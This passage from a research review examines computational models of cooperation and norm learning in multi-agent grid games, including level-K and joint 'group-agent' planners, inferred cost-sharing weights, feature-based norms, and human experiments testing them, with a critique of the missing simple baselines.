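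*Action-Graph Policies* (2026) proves a general version of this result. In its setting, exactly one of N agents must act while the others hold back, and the ideal joint policy picks each agent equally often. No set of independent policies can reproduce that joint policy. If each agent acts with probability 1/N, exactly one acts in 50% of cases with two agents and in 44% with three. The agents could succeed every time if agent 1 always acted and the others never did, but they would lose the even split and would need some way to settle on agent 1.

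### Planning against the partner

In the competitive mode, each agent maximises its own utility on the assumption that the other does the same. This threatens an endless regress, because Blue's best move depends on Yellow's, which depends on Blue's. Level-K planning cuts the regress short. A level-0 player plans as if it were alone on the grid. A level-1 player best-responds to a level-0 partner, a level-2 player to a level-1 partner, and so on. For player i at level k,

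Q_i^k(s, a_i) = Σ P(s′ | s, a_i) [ U_i(s, a_i, s′) + γ max Q_i^k(s′, a_i′) ]

P(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ P(s′ | s, a_i, a_j) π_j^(k−1)(s, a_j)

The second line accounts for the partner's strategy by averaging over the moves that a partner j one level lower would make. This turns the partner into a predictable part of the environment and leaves an ordinary planning problem for one agent.

On the dilemma grid, a level-0 player heads for the middle because that route is shorter. A level-1 player expects this and heads for the middle too, because it then has an even chance of 8 points and otherwise loses only a point or two, so it expects at least 3. If it went round by the side, its partner would score first and it would lose two points, and if it stayed put, it would get nothing. A level-2 player predicts that a level-1 partner will head for the middle, so it does the same. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues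 used K = 1 and report similar results with higher values.

Two earlier models also limit how many steps players reason about each other. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume that players at step 0 choose at random and that players at step k respond to a mixture of all the lower steps. An average of 1.5 steps fits data from many games. The 2016 planner replaces the random player with one who pursues a goal and ignores the partner. This is possible only because a person can imagine crossing a grid alone, whereas a payoff table has no one-player version. Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008), in *Game Theory of Mind*, apply bounded recursion to games with sequences of moves, and their players also have to estimate how many steps ahead an opponent thinks. The 2016 planner fixes that number in advance, so when two level-1 players meet, each underestimates the other's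 level.

Self-interested planning can lead to accommodation. On one of the grids that Munoz de Cote and Littman tested, neither player could reach its goal unless the other stepped aside. They ran an algorithm that computes a correlated equilibrium, in which the players' moves may depend on each other but neither gains by deviating. Player A stepped into B's goal and waited there while B walked to a far corner. A then returned to its starting square, and from there both reached their goals on the same turn. Their scores, a reward of 100 minus costs, were 68.2 and 70.1. On the prisoner's dilemma grid, the same algorithm sent both players to the centre and each scored 46.5, although about 89 each was possible.

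Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) note in *Theory of Minds* that level-K planning does not produce cooperation when cooperation is a dominated strategy, one that earns less whatever the others do. This is why the 2016 planner also has a cooperative mode.

### Reading the partner and responding

To choose between the two modes, the agent first uses inverse planning to infer which one its partner is using. It works out the policy it would follow in the partner's position in each mode, then uses that policy to calculate how likely the partner's steps are under the corresponding intention. The agent therefore needs no separate theory of what cooperation looks like on each new grid.

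At β = 4, a single step can make an observer almost certain that a partner intends to cooperate. On the dilemma grid, a planner who ignores the partner takes the longer route only about once in 900 choices, and a level-1 player does so even less often. If a cooperative partner would take it half the time, one step towards the side multiplies the odds of a cooperative intention by at least 450 and raises a 50% belief to more than 99%. This confidence depends on the assumption that planners rarely err. At β = 1, a planner who ignores the partner would take the longer route about 15% of the time, so the same step would raise the belief only to about 77%.

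Once the agent has labelled the partner's behaviour as cooperative or competitive, old strategies for repeated dilemmas become usable again. With tit-for-tat, the agent returns the partner's last intention in the next round, even if the grid has changed. Alternatively, it can learn by reinforcement which of the two modes earns more points. A tit-for-tat agent responds to exploitation by competing in the next round, whereas a reinforcement learner may learn to exploit a partner who keeps cooperating, since competing then earns 8 points instead of 7.

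The two modes also reduce the unlimited list of possible plans to four combinations, because each player either carries out its part of the group plan or best-responds to the other. In the thesis, Kleiman-Weiner uses the values of these combinations to describe what makes a game hard. The "temptation" is what a player gains by best-responding to a partner who follows the group plan. In the payoff table it is 8 − 7 = 1. The "cost of autonomy" is the difference between what a player could expect if a group-agent really controlled both circles and what it gets when each player carries out its part separately. It is close to zero in Hi-Lo and high on the clockwise-or-anticlockwise grid. Kleiman-Weiner contrasts two chefs who each cook one course, and have little left to coordinate after deciding who makes dessert, with two who make a single dish together.

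Norms in the 2016 model reduce what agents lose by acting autonomously, but they don't reduce the temptation, which the agent handles by choosing a mode. Bicchieri's norms instead change what the players prefer to do in the dilemma itself.

### Learning who bears the cost

In one of the 2016 grids, one player must go round the other. That player takes three steps and earns 10 − 3 = 7 points. The other player waits, then takes one step so that both reach their goals on the same turn, and earns 9. Either player can go round. The group-agent values the plan at 9w + 7(1 − w) if player 1 waits, and at 7w + 9(1 − w) if player 1 goes round. At w = 0.5 both plans are worth 8, so the group-agent has no reason to prefer either.

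A small bias breaks the tie. At w = 0.6, the plan in which player 1 waits is worth 8.2 and the other is worth 7.8. The ratio of their softmax weights is e^(4 × 0.4) ≈ 5, so the group-agent prefers player 1 to wait by about 5 to 1. These figures ignore discounting; with γ = 0.9, the odds are about 4.6 to 1. The last column of the table shows how often one player waits and the other goes round if each picks its role independently.

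| w | Value if player 1 waits | Value if player 1 goes round | Odds that player 1 waits | Roles fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.55 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 2.2 to 1 | 57% |
| 0.6 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 5 to 1 | 72% |
| 0.7 | 8.4 | 7.6 | 25 to 1 | 92% |

The bias helps only if both players share it. If each player thinks it counts for more than the other, each expects the other to go round. Munoz de Cote and Littman tested an extreme case in which each player assumes that its partner is trying to help it, which amounts to planning with w = 1 for player 1 and w = 0 for player 2. On the grid where one player had to step aside, the two collided indefinitely and each ended up with −20.

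In the 2016 model, the players bring their weights together by treating w as something to infer from the history H of their play:

P(w | H) ∝ P(H | w) P(w)

The likelihood of each w comes from the two individual policies that the group-agent would produce with it. Each player starts from w = 0.5 and updates after every round. Suppose a player considers only the values 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and initially finds them equally likely. In the first round, player 1 goes round and player 2 waits. This happens with probability 0.69 if w is 0.4, 0.25 if it is 0.5 and 0.03 if it is 0.6. The player's belief in w = 0.4 therefore rises from one third to 0.71, and the predicted chance that player 1 goes round next time rises from 50% to 73%. A second round with the same result raises that chance to 79%.

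Both players see the same history, so their estimates converge without communication. They learn a weight, w, that sets whose losses count for less, rather than a sequence of moves. The planner applies w before it chooses a route, so the norm also transfers to other grids. On a new grid where one player must back out of a corridor, for example, the same weight determines who backs out.

### Habits that belong to one grid

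Weights cannot help the players choose between clockwise and anticlockwise, since both directions give each player the same score. Instead, the planner keeps a function N_G(s, a₁, a₂), based on how often the pair has taken each joint action in each state, and adds it to Q_G. If the players succeed by chance in both going clockwise, and this adds 0.5 points to the value of that plan, each then goes clockwise with a probability of 88%. They now match 79% of the time instead of 50%. If a second clockwise success adds another 0.5 points, they match 96% of the time.

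The habit meets part of the definition of a norm, because the players follow it and expect each other to follow it. The count changes the joint plan, and each player uses that plan to predict what the partner will do. Player 1 therefore expects player 2 to go clockwise for the same reason that player 1 goes clockwise. But neither player represents the idea that the other ought to go clockwise.

A count attached to particular squares doesn't carry over to a grid with different squares. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that norms about features, such as tile colour, could carry over between tasks that share those features.

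Competitive players also form habits. A player can learn to predict its partner better by raising the predicted value of the partner's moves that went with earlier successes. It then expects the partner to repeat those moves and chooses its best response. A player can also reinforce its own moves whenever it reaches its goal, without predicting the partner at all. Either way, two self-interested players can settle on moving clockwise because each gains from it. These habits don't carry over to grids without shared states either.

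The competitive habits show that convention doesn't require planning as "we" in the 2016 model, at least when the players' interests coincide. Planning as a group makes a difference on the dilemma grid, where a competitive player can exploit a habit of going round by the sides by taking the middle.

### Why the division can stay unequal

On the detour grid, chance may decide who goes round first. The learning rule then works against taking turns, because its inference about w treats that first sacrifice as evidence that the player's points count for less, which makes the same player more likely to go round again. If the roles stay fixed for 30 rounds, one player ends up with 210 points and the other with 270, whereas taking turns would have given them 240 each. The total is 480 either way, so a group-agent with equal weights values both arrangements equally.

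It also favours players who insist on their preferred arrangement. In the example with three possible weights, a round in which both players wait is equally likely at w = 0.4 and at w = 0.6, so a stand-off favours neither player. A player that revises its estimate more slowly will hold out longer, and when its partner gives way, that counts as evidence in its favour. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect this result from theories of virtual bargaining, in which people do what they would have agreed to if they could have negotiated. When an equal split isn't possible, more patient players who insist on the advantage get a larger share. Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination in dynamic interactions by converging on tacitly agreed joint plans*, likewise observe that a competitive player can try to impose an arrangement that benefits both players but is unfair.

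An unequal weight can be useful. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that prior expectations about w might help a boss and an employee work together, though they acknowledge that more reliable coordination may reduce fairness. But the model cannot distinguish an accepted difference in roles from one that began with a coin flip or a stubborn partner.

Inequality can arise even without a tie. Munoz de Cote and Littman expected their algorithm to send both players round the sides of their prisoner's dilemma grid, but it found a slightly better plan, in which one player walks to the nearer goal in the centre and waits beside it until the other reaches the goal at the side. With the scoring of the 2016 study, such a plan would be worth 8 + 7 = 15 points, against 14 if both went round. A group-agent that considers only the total would choose this plan regardless of which player got the 8.

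Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that the group utility could include other preferences, such as an aversion to inequality. The effect would depend on whether the aversion applies to each round or to the running totals. Suppose the group-agent loses 0.1 points for each point of difference between the players' scores in a round. On the detour grid the difference is 2 whichever player goes round, so the penalty is the same for both plans and doesn't affect the choice between them. Now suppose the penalty applies to the running totals instead, and the first round ends 7 to 9. Repeating the roles would bring the totals to 14 and 18, whereas swapping them would bring both to 16. The penalty would then favour swapping by 0.4 points, equal to the bias at w = 0.6.

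Munoz de Cote and Littman built fairness into their algorithm. It first computes how much each player could secure against a hostile partner, then looks for the outcome that gives the worse-off player the largest possible gain over that amount. To find this outcome, it solves the group-agent's problem for different values of w. If one plan favours player 1 and another favours player 2, the players alternate between them in the right proportion. Each player keeps to the agreed plans because, if it deviated, its partner would try to hold its score down. On the grid where someone had to step aside, the players alternated between scores of 79.6 and 77.7 and averaged 78.7 each.

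Both programs use the same weighted sum, but Munoz de Cote and Littman's algorithm uses w to search for a fair outcome, whereas the 2016 planner infers w from what has already happened. In the 2016 model, players can learn from experience to cooperate, but they will learn to share fairly only if someone writes fairness into the utility.

### What the researchers supplied

According to Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, social norms emerge as agents learn both a strategy and how to carry it out. The table separates what the agents learn from what the researchers gave them.

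| Question for the agent | Supplied in advance | Learned from play | Use on a new grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate or compete? | Both modes, and the rule for responding to the partner | Which mode the partner is using | Yes |
| Who bears the cost? | A group utility that adds up weighted scores, with w starting at 0.5 | The value of w | Yes |
| Which of several equal plans? | A bonus for repeating joint actions | The counts for each state | No |
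| What will a competitor do? | A level-0 partner who plans as if alone | Which moves have worked before | Only if the grids share states |

The agents also know the rules of the grid and each other's goals. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treat these goals as common knowledge and leave for later work cases where players must discover what their partner wants. The researchers also chose the settings β = 4 and γ = 0.9.

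The most important item on the list is the group-agent. The agents don't invent it from experience. They can already plan as "we" before the first round, and they learn when to do so and how to break ties. The model can therefore show what agents could do with this ability, but not where it comes from. In the thesis, Kleiman-Weiner sets out Bratman's definition of a joint intention and leaves to future work how the model might capture some aspects of it.

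Agents can also learn to cooperate in unfamiliar places without a built-in group-agent. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), researchers trained a single policy on a huge variety of layouts of Overcooked, a cooking game for two, using a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. The agents worked better with unfamiliar partners than agents that had trained with many partners, and they achieved higher cooperation scores with people. But Overcooked rewards both cooks for the same dishes, so the agents only had to learn how to cooperate, not whether to.

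## The planner tested on pairs of people

People playing on the 2016 grids have to both decide whether to cooperate and work out the moves, so their play can test the two-mode planner. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paired them at random. Each player first practised alone in a short tutorial on the controls, the penalty for moving and the value of the goals. Each pair then played 30 rounds of one game in real time, for bonuses proportional to their points. About 50 pairs played each of four games.

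The researchers did not tell players how many rounds there would be. Players who know which round is the last have nothing to lose by competing in it. If both expect competition in the last round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Players had 30 seconds for each move, and the game ended if someone ran out of time on two moves in a row. The analysis covers only pairs who finished all 30 rounds. This may overstate how often people cooperate, because players whose partners kept exploiting them had more reason to leave. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues do not report how many pairs dropped out.

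Games A and B are coordination games. Game A is the clockwise-or-anticlockwise grid. Players can score poorly in this kind of game even when their interests don't conflict. On a similar grid that Munoz de Cote and Littman tested, two simulated players who each assumed the other would help sometimes collided and averaged 45.7 points, while players who coordinated averaged 82.8.

Games C and D are social dilemmas. In Game C, the detour grid, the player who goes round takes a risk, because the partner needs only one step to score and can end the round early. Game D appears to be the dilemma grid with the short middle route, since it is the only one of the four games that offers each player two goals.

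### What the researchers counted

For each round, the researchers recorded whether both players reached a goal, which under the rules means reaching it on the same turn. They treated this as the sign of cooperation and coded each pair's session as a string of 30 ones and zeros.

The measure combines the two levels of choice that the model separates. A zero in game D may mean that a player competed, or that two cooperative players mistimed their steps. In game A, two players can score a one by luck.

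An average over all pairs can also be misleading. If half the pairs succeeded together in every round and the other half never did, the average would be 50% throughout, even though no pair succeeded half the time. The researchers therefore split the pairs with k-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts data points into a chosen number of groups so that each point is closest to the average of its own group. They chose two groups and got one that cooperated a lot and one that cooperated little. The algorithm would have returned two groups even if the pairs had been spread evenly between the extremes, so the clusters are a way to display the data but don't show that there are two kinds of pair.

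In all four games, some pairs settled on a cooperative plan. In the coordination games, most pairs often cooperated successfully, but a few seldom did. The pattern was reversed in the dilemmas, where most pairs seldom cooperated and a few often did.

### How well the model predicted

Before each round, the model received the pair's full history of play. It inferred the players' intentions and the norms they had formed, then sampled a prediction of what the pair would do next. The model used the same parameter settings for every pair. Its predictions for two pairs could therefore differ only because of random sampling or because the pairs had already played differently.

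The researchers then compared each pair's rate of joint success with the rate the model predicted for it. They did the same for two restricted versions of the model, one that always competes and one that always cooperates. The table gives the correlations across pairs, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relation.

| Game | Type | Full model | Always competes | Always cooperates |
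|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Coordination | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| B | Coordination | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| C | Dilemma | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| D | Dilemma | 0.97 | −0.09 | −0.03 |

The restricted versions probably fail in game D because each makes much the same prediction for every pair. The version that always competes predicts that both players will head for the middle, and the version that always cooperates predicts that both will go round by the sides. Neither can represent a player who starts by cooperating and stops after a betrayal. The real pairs differed a lot in how often they succeeded, but the predictions differed mainly by chance, and the correlation was near zero.

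In a coordination game, a model with one mode can still learn from a pair's history, because both modes include habits. In game A, the two restricted versions do about equally well, which fits the earlier point that self-interested players can also settle on a direction. In game B, the version that always cooperates accounts for 83% of the variation between pairs (0.91 squared), and the full model accounts for 94%. Being able to switch modes therefore adds little in game B, although it adds a great deal in the dilemmas.

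### Would a simpler rule have done as well?

Pairs tend to repeat themselves, so a model that is given a pair's history can use the repetition to predict results without representing why the pair behaves as it does. The obvious check is a baseline that predicts that each round will repeat the last round's result. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report no such baseline, and neither does Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 thesis, which presents the same correlations. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues chose the rules of the grids so that researchers could compare the human data with Munoz de Cote and Littman's algorithms, but the 2016 paper does not include that comparison.

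The baseline would have scored extremely well. It predicts that each round from 2 to 30 will repeat the result of the round before, so its total for a pair can differ from the true total by at most one round in 30, whatever it guesses for the first round. If the pairs' success rates had a standard deviation of 0.2, an error of that size could not lower the correlation below 0.98.

This would be true even if the baseline were nearly always wrong. Suppose a pair succeeds in every odd round and fails in every even one. From the second round on, the baseline gets every prediction wrong, yet it predicts 15 or 16 successes in total, close to the pair's actual 15. The correlation measures whether a model gets the totals right, and the history almost determines those totals.

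The comparison is a little unfair to the planner because its random draws add noise to its predictions. Even so, a correlation of 0.97 is weak evidence for the full model. The match between the predicted and actual spread of success rates is also weak evidence, because the baseline would reproduce that spread almost exactly.

The restricted versions show that access to the history isn't enough, because they presumably saw the same records and still failed in the dilemmas. But removing a mode also removes the ability to switch, and so most of the model's ability to track rises and falls in a pair's cooperation. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, a 2026 paper on what researchers can learn by removing parts of a model's input, notes that such results depend on how the parts are removed and which behaviour is measured. The 2016 comparison rules out players with one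 fixed mode, but not players who have no modes and continue as before.

Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, advise modellers always to include simpler models and to give every competing model a real chance of fitting the data. One of their examples is the "choice kernel", which tracks how often a person has recently chosen each option and favours the options chosen most. They also combine it with a model that learns from rewards. Researchers could similarly add the planner to a pure habit rule on the grids and measure how much the predictions improve.

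The most informative rounds would be those in which a pair changes course, because the baseline always gets them wrong. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) show why such changes matter in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. In one of their tasks, one option is rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after 50 trials. A model that mostly repeats the last choice predicts a learner's choices reasonably well one trial at a time, since it misses little except the switch. But when the model makes the choices itself, it tends to stay with the old option after the swap.

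Namazova and colleagues found a similar gap in Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained on human choices from 160 experiments. Centaur predicted choices in this task better than the model it was built from, but adapted less well to the swap when it made its own choices. The published test of the 2016 planner always gave it the real pair's history. A test corresponding to Centaur's would let two copies of the planner play each other from the first round and check whether cooperative and competitive pairs emerge in the same proportions as among people.

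Another check would show whether reading the partner's moves improves the predictions. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) uses "history sufficiency" for the hypothesis that a person's past choices already contain all the available information about the next one. A similar test on the grids would hide the routes and leave only the string of ones and zeros. If the predictions were just as good, inferring intentions from steps would have added nothing to them.

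### Reading intentions from a few steps

An experiment that Kleiman-Weiner added in the thesis gives better evidence for that inference. People judged from a few moves how cooperative two players were, and the model made the same judgements. A habit of repeating past results could not help with this task.

When both players moved towards the outer goals of a dilemma grid, people inferred from this one step that the players meant to cooperate. If the blue player moved towards the middle instead, people saw this as slightly competitive. If blue then waited for the yellow player, they judged blue to be as cooperative as yellow, but if blue went straight for the goal, they became more confident that blue was competing. When the two collided in the middle, both looked competitive, but blue could reverse that impression by waiting afterwards.

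A second grid worked like a four-way stop, where one player had to let the other pass. Across both grids, the model's judgements correlated with people's at 0.9. It erred mainly by overestimating cooperation after the players collided at the crossing. Kleiman-Weiner suggests it may have overweighted the moment before, when both players had waited. People may also have been judging whether the two were acting as a coordinated group, which is different from whether each one meant well.

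*Cooperation and competition* (Zhang, 2018), a master's thesis that Kleiman-Weiner co-supervised, also combined an experiment on judging players with one on playing. The model with both modes again fitted the data better than restricted versions. This evidence comes from the same group and the same kind of comparison, so it does not settle whether a rule based on habit would have predicted play equally well.

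### What remains open about norms and joint intentions

The 2016 results provide little direct evidence about the norms in the model. The measure does not record which way a pair went round in game A or who took the detour in game C, so a pair in which one player always takes the detour and a pair who take turns can both score 30 out of 30. Kleiman-Weiner later wrote in a summary of the thesis that many pairs developed roles and norms after a few rounds, but gave no figures.

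Each pair also played only one game, so the experiment could not show whether a norm carries over to another game. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues list more robust cooperation across environments as a main contribution and say they were studying how it extends to new environments. The thesis repeats this two years later. The summary makes the stronger claim that people reciprocated even when the game changed after each interaction, again without data.

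The setting was also simpler than most in which people follow norms. The players could see each other's goals, and neither could fine, rebuke or report the other. A player could respond to betrayal only through later moves, such as competing in the next round. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave punishment and communication to future work. The results therefore can't show whether players thought their partners *ought* to go round by the sides, as a social norm in Bicchieri's sense requires.

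The results also do not show that successful pairs planned as "we". The always-competing version of the model considers only the current round, which makes it a weak stand-in for self-interest. A selfish player who thinks ahead has good reason to cooperate. Suppose ten rounds of the dilemma remain and the partner will compete for good after a betrayal. Under the dilemma's payoffs, cooperating throughout earns 70 points, while competing earns 8 points once and then 4 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 44. Such a player would go round by the sides just as a partner in a joint plan would, and would also start competing after a betrayal.

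The two explanations predict different behaviour in a round that both players know is the last. A selfish player would take the middle, with no future rounds to consider, while a player who reasons as part of a team would still go round. The researchers hid the number of rounds, which kept this end effect out of their data but also meant they could not see which players would have cooperated even in a known last round.

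## Norms learned as shared preferences over features of a task

Each pair in that experiment played on a single grid, and the planner's habits are tied to particular squares. But many everyday norms apply in places people have never visited. *Feature-based Joint Planning and Norm Learning in Collaborative Games* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of "curb your dog", which an owner can follow on any street. In the paper's model, agents learn which features of a situation their group prefers, so they can look for the same features on a new grid.

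### A bonus that everyone shares

Ho and colleagues represent a norm as a bonus that every member of the group adds to the rewards of the task. In state s the bonus is

R_norm(s) = θ₁Φ₁(s) + θ₂Φ₂(s) + …

where Φ₁ is 1 if the first feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and θ₁ is the weight the group gives to that feature. A negative weight marks something to avoid. Agent i then plans with the total

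R_i(s) = R_individual,i(s) + R_norm(s)

For example, a norm of driving on the right gives all drivers a bonus for states in which cars are on the right. Each driver keeps right and expects the others to do the same, because they all plan with the same bonus. Unlike the weight w in the previous model, which sets whose points count for more, θ determines which situations the group prefers.

Agents collect the bonus on every turn, so it can outweigh the reward for finishing the task. Ho and colleagues set the discount rate to 0.95, which makes one extra point per turn, collected for ever, worth 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20 points. If reaching the goal is worth less than that, the agent earns more by staying in a favoured spot than by finishing.

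The agents learn the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out from behaviour what rewards an agent is pursuing. Each agent treats the history of everyone's moves as the choices of a group-agent and looks for the weights that best explain them. As with w, agents who share a history all arrive at the same weights. Ho and colleagues assume that all the players want the same outcome, which makes the task easier because the agents don't have to separate the norm from anyone's private aims.

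The bonus changes what agents want, as Bicchieri's norms do, but it doesn't depend on their expectations. Agents in this model assume that everyone shares the bonus, and they have no concept of anyone objecting to a breach. In NormGym, by contrast, Li and colleagues define a norm by public sanctions and keep it separate from the agent's own objective.

### Passing in a hallway

The Hallway task shows how these agents differ from agents that only predict each other. Two players start at opposite ends of the middle row of a grid five squares long and three wide. Each player's goal is the other's starting square, four steps away. The round ends when either player reaches their goal, and counts as a success only if both arrive on the same turn. They can't both go straight ahead, so at least one has to leave the middle row and come back, which makes the shortest joint solution six turns. The other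 can use the opposite outer row, or stay in the middle row and wait two turns. Six of the nine combinations of rows work, because the players only need to choose different rows.

Ho and colleagues compare their norm learner with a best-response learner, which counts its partner's past moves, gives recent ones more weight and plans the best reply. Suppose player 1 has just passed through the centre while player 2 went along the top. Player 1 expects player 2 to use the top again, so the centre and the bottom look equally good. Player 2 expects player 1 in the centre, so the top and the bottom look equally good. If both choose at random, each of these four results has a probability of 0.25:

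| | Player 2 stays at the top | Player 2 moves to the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stays in the centre** | They pass as before | They pass in a new way |
| **Player 1 moves to the bottom** | They pass in a new way | They collide |

The pair therefore repeats its solution with probability 0.25, finds a different one with probability 0.5 and collides with probability 0.25. If the players instead ignored the past and chose each row a third of the time, which is also an equilibrium of this game, they would collide in a third of rounds.

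Norm learners instead infer what the pair is doing. Their features record whether each player is above, level with or below the row of that player's goal. Each of the six features can have a weight of −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible norms. For example, suppose only two of these are possible. With no norm, the group-agent would use each of the six workable combinations equally often. With a norm favouring "player 1 in the centre, player 2 at the top", it would use that combination 90% of the time. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, seeing this combination in one round raises the probability of the norm to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.167) = 0.84, and seeing it in a second raises it to 0.97. Both players draw this conclusion, so both keep the same positions.

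In the first experiment, 25 pairs recruited on Mechanical Turk played 20 rounds, and each player earned a ten-cent bonus for every joint success. Ho and colleagues excluded one pair because of missing data and another because it succeeded in no more than half the rounds. The other 23 pairs succeeded in an average of 17.5 rounds, 15.2 of them in the minimum six steps.

People changed rows between rounds only 14% of the time, about as often as the norm learners and far less often than the best-responders. Ho and colleagues also measured the entropy of each pair's choices, which is zero if the pair always uses the same combination of rows and rises as its choices become more spread out. Pairs of people averaged 0.68, compared with 0.34 for norm learners and 1.34 for best-responders. People collided more often than norm learners and less often than best-responders, which Ho and colleagues consider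 consistent with noisy norm learning.

The scores are a poor basis for comparing the simulated agents with people, because the agents learned only between rounds. Two best-responders that collided could keep colliding until the round ended, whereas a person could step aside.

### Staying put without a shared norm

The contrast between the models depends on what a best-responder does when two rows look equally good. Ho and colleagues assumed that it does not tend to repeat its previous choice, and they concede that future studies need to rule out this tendency in people. A little inertia is enough to remove this contrast. If each best-responder in the example keeps its old row 86% of the time, each switches in 14% of rounds, just as people did. The pair then repeats its solution with probability 0.74, finds a new one with probability 0.24 and collides with probability 0.02.

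Inertia can also be sensible. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Haller and Crawford (1990) analysed optimal play in repeated coordination games between players with identical preferences. In some of their examples, players use a precedent as a focal point, a solution that stands out to both, and keep to it. A player in the Hallway who thinks the partner might also switch has a good reason to stay, even without a bonus for any particular row.

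People may still over-correct as the simulated best-responders do. *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads* (Mohan and Biro, 2026) reports an experiment in which two people each picked one of two colours on a screen and scored if they matched. When there were seven colours in total, pairs could succeed by converging on a shared ranking. Among the pairs that converged, those told that matching colours would score took 151 trials on average, and those left to discover it took 70. Mohan and Biro suggest that the informed players tried to model their partners and kept adjusting to each other, whereas the others could track which colours scored. The strategies that players reported afterwards did not support this explanation, though Mohan and Biro warn that the answers varied a lot in how detailed they were.

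### From one courtyard to another

In their second experiment, Ho and colleagues tried a harder test, a change of layout. Pairs played ten rounds in a courtyard where they could head straight for their goals through entrances in the walls, then ten in a courtyard where they first had to move up to reach the entrances. In both layouts, they needed a way to get past each other.

The second layout separates norms that look alike in the first. A player who has always kept level with the goal has also kept level with the entrance, and in the new courtyard these are different rows. Ho and colleagues simulated norm learners with three sets of features:

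- Goal-relative features record whether each player is above, below or level with the goal.
- Entrance-relative features do the same for the entrances.
- Agent-relative features record whether one player is above, below or level with the other.

Ho and colleagues analysed 42 of the 45 pairs, excluding three because of technical errors. For each player, they took the most frequent row in each courtyard. These choices were clearly associated across the two courtyards, whereas they would have been unrelated if pairs had started from scratch in the second. The best-fitting mixture of models had a weight of 0.79 on goal-relative features, 0.21 on entrance-relative features and 0 on agent-relative features.

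This is good evidence that people carried something over, but weaker evidence that it was a shared norm. Ho and colleagues call the goal and entrance features "asocial" because they don't refer to the other player. Someone who thinks only "I keep level with my goal" could take that habit into the new courtyard, and a best-responder could likewise carry over a prediction of the partner's row relative to a landmark. The second experiment did not include a best-response model of this kind. The mixture also describes the whole sample, so we can't tell from it whether individual pairs combined the two kinds of landmark or different pairs used different kinds.

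As in the planner, the joint intention was part of the design. The agents learn the weights, but the researchers supplied the list of features, the group-agent and the assumption that everyone adopts whatever norm the history suggests.

### Other evidence that conventions carry over

Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a narrower kind of transfer. Twenty-three pairs of people tried to pick the same option from a row of four, only some of which gave a reward. After five tries at each of three problems, they moved on to three new ones, two of which had two equally good options. On the first try at these two, pairs coordinated much better when the good options were the same as in an earlier problem than when the set had changed. A convention about particular options therefore carried over to a new task when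 the same options were still good.

Conventions about words can extend to new objects. In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), pairs who had settled on descriptions for some abstract shapes came to describe alike similar shapes they had never discussed. People can also work out a new solution together immediately. The pairs in *Instantaneous Conventions* changed how they used and interpreted signals as soon as the constraints of the task changed. Some pairs in the second courtyard may also have worked out a new solution this way, but that would not explain why their choices there were related to their earlier ones.

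A general principle may also carry over from one game to another. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017), in *Coordination and Transfer*, had groups of eight play 75 stag hunts, two-player games in which cooperating is best for both but risky if the partner might not. The groups then played games in which everyone chose a number from 1 to 7 and tried to match, for example, the lowest or the middle choice of the others. Everyone earned more if they all chose the same high number. People who had played the stag hunts chose higher numbers than people who had not, especially in groups that had settled on cooperating. The two kinds of game share no rows, landmarks or actions, so these players seem to have learned something like "go for what is best for everyone".

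Such a principle is fragile in a large group. In a pilot session that settled a bet between Cooper and Van Huyck, two groups learned to cooperate in stag hunts, then played a game in which payoffs depended on the lowest number anyone in the group chose. Their choices soon fell to the safe option. If each person follows the principle with probability 0.8, a player in a stag hunt has an 80% chance of meeting a cooperator, but the chance that seven others all cooperate is only 21% (0.8⁷).

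### When following the norm is costly

Players in the Hallway and the courtyards had no conflict of interest, and Ho and colleagues left competitive games for future work. A shared bonus could in principle support cooperation in the payoff table at the start of the report. Suppose each player gets b extra points for cooperating. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 7 + b, which is more than the 8 from competing if b is above 1. Against a competitor, it is worth b − 1, which is less than the 4 from competing if b is below 5. With a bonus between 1 and 5 points, each player's best reply is to match the other, as in Bicchieri's account. But a player who doesn't adopt the bonus can exploit one who does, and the model doesn't include players without the bonus.

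People don't seem to acquire such a bonus just by cooperating when it earns them more. In *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*, Duffy and Fehr (2017) switched groups of ten between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma by changing only the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, which was 10 or 15 points in the stag hunts and 25 or 30 in the dilemmas. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 20 points. Players met a random, anonymous member of their group in each round, and a die decided when each game ended, so they could in theory have sustained cooperation in the dilemma. Groups often reached full cooperation in the stag hunt, but it never carried over to the dilemma. Players may have cooperated earlier only because they expected to earn more that way, or they may have acquired a preference for cooperating that was too weak to outweigh the extra 5 or 10 points from defecting.

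Anonymity probably matters too. *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior* describes experiments by Juvina and colleagues in which players cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma if they had first played chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way. The researchers attribute this to trust the players had built up in each other, since similarity between the games could not explain all the effects.

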